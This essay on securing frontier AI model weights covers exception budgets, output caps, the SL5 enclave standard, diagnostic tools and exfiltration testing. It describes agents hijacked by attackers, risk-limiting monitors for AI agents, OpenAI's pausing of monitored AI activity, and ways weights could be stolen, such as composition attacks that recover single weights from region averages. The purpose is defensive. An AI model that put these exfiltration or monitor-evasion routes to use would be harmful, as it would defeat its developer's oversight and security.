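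In *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, Liu, Wang and Camp tested whether a budget changes people's behaviour in an experiment with 40 undergraduates. The students had to find screensavers on five websites, and a warning appeared whenever they clicked on a site rated as high risk. Twenty students had no budget, and the other 20 had a budget of risk points. Each visit to a risky site used up between 10 and 20 points. Students with a budget earned $10 for finishing and up to $10 more for unused points, but would lose everything if they ran out.

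| Group | Warnings | Times students continued to the risky site | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 104 | 81 (78%) | 5 minutes 45 seconds |
| Budget with rewards and penalties | 106 | 11 (10%) | 6 minutes |

The difference is large, but the experiment did not test a budget without the money. Students could also find another screensaver in seconds, while an engineer who has to move a model can't choose a safer one instead. The result is most relevant to requests with an easy substitute, such as reading one tensor instead of copying the whole checkpoint.

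Few organisations have adopted this kind of access control. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) suggest conventional methods worked well enough for human users, but expect limits on accumulated risk to suit AI agents, which can take many actions quickly. They tested a system that tracks what an agent has done during a task and intervenes when the total is unusually high. On the hardest of four security benchmarks, it cut the success rate of attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 percent without making the agent less useful. The system also blocked individual actions, such as sending email to an unauthorised address, so these figures don't isolate the effect of limiting the total.

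Google's reliability engineers use a related idea, the error budget. A service with a 99.9 percent availability target may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. If it is down for longer, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within its target. An error budget counts failures that have already happened and that customers can see. A developer has to act before a model is stolen, so an exception budget has to count opportunities for theft. This gives weaker feedback, because a team that stays within its budget doesn't learn whether the cap was low enough.

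### When the budget runs out

Suppose a team has reached its limit of six open exceptions and an engineer asks for a seventh. The security team can refuse, require the engineer's team to close an existing exception first, or send the request to a named executive.

Refusal is the simplest rule, but it favors old exceptions over the new one. If two of the six belong to finished jobs, the engineer has to wait while access that nobody needs stays open. The second rule gives her a reason to find those two and ask their owners to close them. Closing an exception must include deleting the copies and shutting the routes. Otherwise, the team can free a place in the budget while the old path still works.

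When all six are in real use, an executive can decide whether the new job is worth the extra risk. If so, the executive should approve an increase with its own end date, so that the cap returns to six. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AI agents, in which extra credit can be used only for the approved resources and task and expires when the approved access ends. The scheme also combines waiting requests into one. In their example, an agent under an attacker's influence asks for 22 private code repositories, and the owner sees one strange request instead of 22 that each look ordinary.

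A cap should not rise automatically when people reach it. The system that Du and colleagues tested raises a threshold by half after each intervention, so that it doesn't keep interrupting the agent at the same point. That is reasonable when the intervention only prompts the agent to reconsider, but an exception budget that worked this way would be about 11 times its original size after six overruns.

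### How many requests a cap can handle

If a team may have up to six exceptions open at once, and each lasts half a month on average, Little's law limits it to 12 new exceptions a month over the long run (6 ÷ 0.5 = 12). If the average lifetime grows to a month, the maximum falls to six. The team could reach these maximums only if another request were always waiting when an exception closed.

Requests come at irregular times, so some will arrive when all six places are taken, even if average demand is well below the maximum. The table uses Erlang's loss formula, originally developed to work out how often telephone callers would find every line busy. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that engineers drop a request when all the places are taken.

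| Requests a month | Find the budget full if exceptions last half a month | Find the budget full if they last a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 12% |
| 6 | 5% | 26% |
| 8 | 12% | 39% |
| 12 | 26% | 56% |

A cap of six is more than enough for a team that makes four requests a month and closes them on time. If the same team forgets to close one exception in ten, as in the earlier example, it has 1.8 in use on average and adds 0.4 forgotten ones a month. The forgotten exceptions fill the remaining 4.2 places in about ten and a half months. Somebody then has to find and close them to get new work approved, whereas without a cap they could keep accumulating unnoticed.

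A developer could base the cap on how many exceptions it has needed in the past. Du and colleagues set their thresholds at the 95th percentile of normal use, a level that only one normal task in 20 exceeds. The same method would work for exceptions if the developer first removed forgotten ones from the records. Otherwise, the forgotten exceptions would raise the cap and leave room for access that should have ended.

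### RAND's caps and the 1 GB quota

RAND's SL3 rules allow up to 100 people to run code under an output cap, 50 to use the isolated network and 20 to copy the weights, all without an exception. A developer could use the same numbers as ceilings that also count anyone with an exception, though RAND doesn't explain how it chose them. If the groups didn't overlap, up to 170 people would have some form of flexible access.

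RAND's example of a 1 GB monthly quota has 50 accounts, but RAND allows twice as many people to use that kind of access. Either some of them would have no quota, or RAND meant the two figures as separate illustrations. The quota also doesn't fit RAND's example of an interface limited to 400 KB an hour, which lets out only about 290 MB a month.

A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 TB at 16 bits per weight and 500 GB at 4 bits. Fifty researchers' full quotas allow 600 GB a year, which is more than a whole 4-bit copy. An attacker might take that copy by taking over the system that manages the researchers' accounts, without any of them conspiring.

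The individual quotas therefore need a combined cap, such as RAND's 1 percent a year. For the trillion-parameter model, that cap leaves each person much less than 1 GB a month, whichever size the developer uses.

| Size used for the calculation | 1 percent a year | Equal share for each of 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TB, the full 16-bit weights | 20 GB | 33 MB a month |
| 500 GB, the 4-bit version | 5 GB | 8 MB a month |
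| 200 GB, a tenth of the actual size | 2 GB | 3 MB a month |

Eight megabytes can hold a lot of text but is far too little for the 134 MB tensor the engineer wanted to inspect in the debugging example. A shared pool would be more useful, since many researchers will need less than their equal share. But if the pool held 5 GB for the whole year and each person could still use 1 GB a month, five people could empty it in January.

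A pool that refills gradually avoids this. Parkinson and colleagues use a "token bucket", which refills at a steady rate until it is full. They apply it to an agent's permissions, but it works for data too. If the bucket holds b bytes at the start, refills at r bytes an hour and receives approved top-ups of Δ, the most that can leave in T hours is:

b + rT + Δ

With a 200 MB bucket that refills at 548 KB an hour, at most 5 GB can leave in a year without a top-up. The engineer could send out her tensor at once, and the bucket would replace that amount in about ten days. Under a fixed limit of 400 KB an hour, sending the tensor would have taken two weeks.

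### One open path is enough for theft

The main weakness of counting exceptions is that a thief needs only one. Suppose each exception with a fast route to the outside has a 1 percent chance a year of leading to a theft, independently of the others. Cutting the number of these exceptions from six to three lowers the yearly chance of a theft from about 5.9 percent to about 3 percent. This is worthwhile, but the developer could still lose the whole model through any remaining exception. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own scheme, where the budget limits exposure rather than harm.

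Parkinson and colleagues address this by combining the budget with a ceiling, a set of combinations that are forbidden however much budget remains. In their worked example, the agent under attack tries to read private code and publish it. The budget limits how much code the agent can hold and for how long, while the ceiling blocks publication. The ceiling still applies after the agent's permission to read has ended, because the agent may remember what it read. The example is a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the model, so it shows how the mechanism works but doesn't measure its effectiveness.

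A developer could apply this to weights by refusing an uncapped outside connection to any machine that has held a readable copy until staff have wiped and restarted it. That would have prevented the situation in the earlier example, where one engineer left a model on a test machine and a colleague later got a fast connection for a dataset. A migration would still need both the copy and the connection. Parkinson and colleagues recommend approving each use separately when misuse can't be undone, and RAND's SL3 procedure for copying already requires this.

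A simple count also treats unlike risks as equal, since permission to run one diagnostic function takes up as much of the budget as an uncapped link to a partner. One remedy is to keep separate budgets for different kinds of access. A team might have six places for access under an output cap but none for bulk access, so that every request for bulk access goes to the executive. Another is to assign more points to more dangerous access. Parkinson and colleagues suggest, for example, 1 point for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administrative access, and argue that the order can be sensible even though the exact values are arbitrary. For weights, a points system is less safe than separate budgets because a team could forgo small requests, which may have been harmless anyway, and use the points for a bulk path.

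### How staff may respond to a cap

A team with six places may come to feel entitled to all six, and approvers may stop asking whether a job needs direct access as long as there is room. Budgets that reset can make this worse. Parkinson and colleagues describe a budget-aware role-based scheme whose designers wondered whether users would use up what was left at the end of each period to avoid losing it. A quarterly allowance of exception-days encourages this, but a cap on open exceptions doesn't, because unused places don't expire. A team might still keep an exception open to hold its place, so each exception needs its own reason and end date even when the budget has room. It also helps if the developer doesn't automatically cut next year's cap to this year's use, because that would punish a team for closing exceptions early.

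The best-supported objection is that people may work around a budget that is too tight. JASON proposed its tokens partly because the existing rules for classified information were so rigid. Frustrated military personnel often bypassed them, according to The Washington Times, and people gave documents too low a classification to make them easier to carry between meetings. An engineer who can't get an exception might similarly save the weights on an unlisted machine, or describe a full checkpoint as a small test file. The developer would then have fewer exceptions on record but more untracked copies.

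Demand for exceptions can be very high, as with the hospital overrides described earlier. Salim and colleagues cite logs from Norwegian hospitals in which staff used the exception procedure for 17 percent of all record accesses, and for 54 percent of the active records they opened in one month. A low cap on these overrides would either have interfered with care or driven staff to share logins.

The best argument for an exception budget is that it gives people an approved way to get unusual access, which a flat ban doesn't. Liu and colleagues make this argument for their risk points. But the argument holds only if the cap is close to real demand and the executive answers requests quickly once the budget is used up. Rewarding unspent budget, as they did in their experiment, is riskier with weights because engineers could earn the reward by not reporting what they do.

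A developer can also check whether staff are bypassing the exception process by comparing approved exceptions with the unregistered copies it finds in storage searches and key logs. If a new cap cuts approvals from 12 a month to six but unregistered copies rise from two to eight, the cap has made the record look better while making the weights less secure. If both numbers fall, at least some of the old requests were probably unnecessary.

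## Whether developers can work without exceptions

A budget for exceptions reduces the number open at once, but a thief needs only one that lets data out quickly. A developer might therefore prefer to allow none. It could build the cap on outgoing data into hardware that no manager can switch off, or give engineers tools good enough that they seldom ask for the weights themselves. Otherwise, it has to accept that some jobs need direct access and focus on ending that access on time.

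### A limit that no manager can waive

Expiry dates, reviews and budgets all depend on somebody refusing a reasonable request, perhaps at night while customers are waiting. A hardware limit on transfer speed, however, stays in place until somebody changes the equipment, even if an executive approves a faster transfer during an outage.

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026, applies this idea to a whole company. Its outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Inside that network are weight enclaves, which hold the most sensitive models and the systems that read them.

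| Rule for a weight enclave | What it prevents | What engineers give up |
|---|---|---|
| It occupies one facility and has no direct network link to another enclave | A fast link between sites that stays open | Quick copying, and ordinary training across sites |
| Hardware limits outgoing data | Copying a model out over the network, even if nobody notices the attempt | Large outputs, such as raw tensors |
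| Only tested and signed code runs | Running a thief's own copying program | Writing code and trying it out on the spot |
| Larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media | Bulk copying over a network | Moving a model without a courier |

At least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights must belong to the highest of five vetting tiers. Training, interpretability research and running the model take place inside the enclaves. Most other research happens in the outer network, where staff and AI models can use confined environments to run code that has not passed full human review. The task force wants developers to be able to adopt the whole arrangement within six months of deciding to.

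### What the limit rules out

The standard's network contains no systems the public can reach, so a developer couldn't serve customers directly from it. Thiergart and colleagues designed it mainly for a company close to automating its own research, whose models might be worth more for internal work than as products. A company that still depends on customers would have to run the models it sells somewhere else. In the conference talk *Security*, ten months before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether developers could keep running models at all at SL5.

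The cap also makes it difficult to train a model across several sites. During training, chips repeatedly combine the weight changes they calculate, and one full set of changes to a 1 TB model can also be 1 TB. If the cap let out 5 percent of the model's size a year, sending one set to another enclave would take 20 years. The standard says such training "may prove infeasible" and mentions one speculative alternative, in which couriers carry the changes between sites once a day. If one training step takes 30 seconds, each site would complete 2,880 steps between deliveries, and the copies of the model could become very different.

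The limit also depends on a model being much larger than the outputs people need from it, and automated research could change that. If 10,000 AI agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, at 4 bytes a token, they would produce 2 MB a second. If the enclave allowed that much out, a thief could move 100 GB across its boundary in 14 hours, though the thief would still have to get the data out of the outer network. The 5 percent cap that RAND suggests at SL4 would allow about eight such agents.

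Thiergart and colleagues propose several ways for the enclave to send less. It could remove the model's reasoning from its answers, combine results before sending them, or send only a plan for less capable models outside to carry out. If reasoning made up nine tenths of the text, removing it would raise the number of agents from eight to about 80. The draft sets no figure for the cap, so it isn't yet possible to say how much research would fit under it.

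### Carrying weights on a disk

A disk can carry a whole model past the hardware limit, so somebody has to approve and record each transfer. If the developer's rule provides for the transfer, it is an authorised copy and not strictly an exception. But like an exception, it can leave behind a copy of the model and a key that opens it.

The draft requires encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards" for these disks. It has no separate section on protecting storage media, although it also expects developers to apply most of the controls in existing high-security standards. A useful record would identify the disk, the copy on it, the two approvers and the courier, and list the times the disk left, arrived and was wiped. The developer could withhold the key from the destination until the disk arrives, so that a thief who stole the disk on the way would have only an encrypted file. The developer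 could then destroy the key once the new copy works.

These precautions are easy to follow for a migration every few months, but daily training exchanges would be much harder to supervise. Two enclaves that each sent the other a disk every day would need 730 journeys a year, and five enclaves that all exchanged disks daily would need 7,300. Approvers who sign 20 forms a day have little time to question any of them. If staff forgot to wipe one disk in 1,000, the five enclaves would leave about seven copies behind each year. A strict limit on network transfers can therefore lead to frequent exceptions.

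### Tools that return answers instead of weights

An engineer who can solve her problem without reading the weights has no reason to ask for an exception. RAND makes a similar argument about the number of people with access, saying that more constrained interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

The engineer who suspected damaged weights could use a diagnostic tool that runs inside the boundary. Suppose the 1 TB model has about 7,500 tensors, each with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. The tool compares the model with a known good copy in three steps.

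| Step | What the tool returns | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Find the damaged tensor | Whether each tensor matches the good copy | 0.9 KB |
| Summarise that tensor in both versions | Minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, number of zeros and number of invalid values | 48 bytes |
| Locate the damage | The number of changed weights in each of 4,096 square tiles | 8 KB |

The results are about 9 KB, which takes less than a minute and a half to send out at the capped rate of 400 KB an hour. Sending the raw tensor would take two weeks. If the changed weights are all in one band across the tensor, part of the file probably failed to copy, and the developer can have the system load it again. She has seen only four actual weights, the minimum and maximum of each version.

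The tool's tiles must be fixed. If an engineer could choose any region of the tensor, she could read a single weight by asking for its mean. A minimum region size wouldn't prevent this, because she could compare the means of two regions that differ by one weight. The good copy must also come from the developer's inventory. If she could upload her own, she could fill it with guesses and use the counts to see which were right.

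Thiergart and colleagues call this kind of theft a composition attack, in which someone combines operations that are each allowed. They report that current AI chips lack mechanisms to prevent it. A good tool and a hard output cap are safer together than either is alone. A reviewer may miss a dangerous combination of operations, but if the cap stays in place, even a flawed tool can't release more than 400 KB an hour.

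A migration tool would let an engineer choose a registered copy and an approved destination, then move the weights in encrypted form. It would return its progress, any errors and a hash of each file. For a model in 40 files, the hashes total about 1.3 KB. If the new site uses different chips, the tool may have to convert the files, and the hashes will no longer match. In that case, it could run the same test questions on the model at both sites and report the largest difference in the scores. The engineer never needs a credential that can read the weights, but the tool does, so it must accept only destinations on a list she can't edit.

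Some faults don't depend on the real weights. If a program runs out of memory or fails on an array of the wrong shape, engineers can often reproduce the fault with random numbers in arrays of the same size.

These tools can be useful without replacing every kind of request. In the earlier example, a team that made 12 requests a month would find its budget of six exceptions full 26 percent of the time. If tools handled eight of the 12 requests, that share would fall to 1 percent.

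### Work that still needs the weights

| Task | Why a fixed tool is not enough | Safer form of access |
|---|---|---|
| A fault nobody anticipated | Nobody has written the right check | Direct reading inside the boundary, with the output cap in force |
| New interpretability methods | Researchers change their code after each result | Development on a less sensitive model, then signed code on the restricted one |
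| Repair of damaged storage | The approved tools can't open the file | Two people at a machine with no outside connection |
| Training, conversion and serving | The program has to read every weight | Reviewed code, with a credential that no person can use |
| Hosting by a partner | The partner's machines need a full copy | Sealed hardware if it becomes available, otherwise a contract with a deletion deadline |

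Only the first three tasks require people to work closely with the weights, and interpretability research is probably the hardest to fit under the standard. If each version of a program takes a day to test and sign, and a researcher needs 15 versions, work that might take an afternoon in an ordinary coding tool takes three working weeks. Researchers can avoid much of that delay by trying early versions on another model, unless they are studying something only the restricted model does.

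### The case for governing exceptions

Tools work only for questions that somebody anticipated. Secure hardware is not ready either. Thiergart and colleagues write that new security features for AI chips take years to develop, and that developers must involve the chip makers while the chips are still being designed. A company with weights to protect this year can start an inventory, set end dates and hold reviews now.

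A developer may also have simpler problems to solve first. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops. She estimated informally that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3, and that some were much less secure. Finding and deleting a laptop copy is quicker than building an enclave. Banning exceptions before good tools exist could also drive engineers to make unrecorded copies, just as an overly tight budget could.

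But governance depends on people keeping up the effort for years, and the evidence from access reviews suggests that many don't. The developer can reduce that dependence by keeping the output cap on during every exception that only requires reading the weights. If someone then forgot to close one of these exceptions, that alone wouldn't let the whole model out quickly. Bulk movement would still need approval mainly for migrations, which are few enough for several people to watch each one.

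### What stricter security costs

The best recent evidence that stricter research security burdens developers is OpenAI's report on 18 August 2026 that it had caused "great cost and delays". Besides pausing the research workloads described earlier, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that members of OpenAI's technical staff had spoken publicly earlier in August about slowing down testing during the security upgrade.

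OpenAI gave no total cost, but it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The delays had several causes, including tests of how the models behaved, so isolation doesn't explain all of them. A developer that planned the same restrictions before building a cluster would probably need fewer resources than OpenAI, which added them in a hurry. Still, the statement makes it hard to argue that strong isolation takes few resources.

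Developers can also reduce the burden by limiting the strictest safeguards to their riskiest work. OpenAI required them only for cyber-related work and for work involving Astra, the model whose hacking abilities worried it most. The SL5 standard likewise leaves less risky models outside its enclaves.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of both benefits and costs varied widely. Some thought SL3 protection would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Someone who holds either view has little reason to pay for SL5. Few companies have tried these measures, so the experts' opinions don't settle how much work would be lost.

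Part of the dispute concerns research secrets rather than weights. Thiergart warned of "prohibitive productivity costs" from extreme compartmentalisation, in which each employee sees only a small part of the work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of security to disrupt daily work more when applied to research ideas than to weights, because ideas are spread across people, conversations and documents. They say a developer could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its ideas. Researchers could then discuss a model freely while a hardware limit protected its weights.

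Thiergart also doubted that leading engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The later standard would not require them to, because its outer network can include offices in places such as San Francisco if they meet the same physical security rules. Ordinary offices would not qualify, since the rules prohibit wireless devices and allow windows only where safety codes require them.

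### Whether anyone would adopt it

Some sceptics think no company will accept isolation this strict. They expect managers to ask for protection against leading states, reject the isolation it requires, and then build something weaker and call it equivalent. RAND's SL5 list gives this view some support, since it allows a few external connections to a network it describes as completely isolated.

Competition makes developers more likely to refuse tighter security. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, argues that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind if its rivals don't do the same. He wants the US government to help develop the necessary technology in advance, so that companies or agencies could use it if they needed it. The plan starts with small facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. Full-scale facilities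 would cost tens of billions of dollars. Government help would reduce the cost to any one company, but it wouldn't ensure that a company used the technology.

RAND's SL4 list calls for a company's security staff to have the power to refuse requests, and for the company to put preventing leaks ahead of its other goals. A security officer who can't refuse can only advise, and the product team may decide that the outage is more urgent.

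A security officer's power to stop a cluster can be expensive to use. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. If a company values a cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, stopping it for a day costs $4.8 million. Few security officers would stop it on suspicion alone unless they knew the chief executive would support them.

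OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for monitoring its AI systems. When the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A developer could apply the same default to weights, so that a request for a fast route fails unless its supporters can show in time that it is safe. Staff would still need to see the rule used. If the security team has never refused a senior manager's request, either every request was reasonable or the team can't refuse one in practice.

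### Testing for forgotten routes

A developer that adopts a hard limit also needs to know whether someone has opened a way around it. A program can check for this by repeatedly trying to send harmless data out of the protected system. The NIST text in the SL5 standard requires tests of this kind but leaves their frequency to the developer. RAND's SL4 list includes automated and manual attempts to take the weights out. OpenAI says it is investing in using its own models to continuously test its research boundaries with simulated attacks.

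A simple version would run on every machine that can read the weights and send random data to an outside server that the developer owns. A connection capped at 400 KB an hour lets through about 1.1 KB in ten seconds. If more than 10 KB arrives in that time, the route is too fast, so the program stops sending and alerts the security team. The program doesn't need permission to read the weights and shouldn't have it.

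In the hypothetical March migration, this test would have found the transfer machine's ordinary internet connection, but it would also have raised an alarm every day while the migration was running. The team would need to silence that alarm for the approved route until a set end date, because silencing it permanently would create another forgotten exception.

These tests can detect a forgotten route but don't prevent its use. A program that runs once a day has an 8 percent chance of finding a route that is open for two hours, and a thief with a fast connection needs far less time to copy the weights. The program also can't find a disk in a drawer, a machine missing from the inventory or a route that needs a credential it doesn't have. Nevo therefore proposes quarterly exercises in which US government teams attack important AI systems, sometimes with an insider's credentials. Between exercises,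 the security team can check its program by opening a harmless test route without warning and timing how long the alarm takes.
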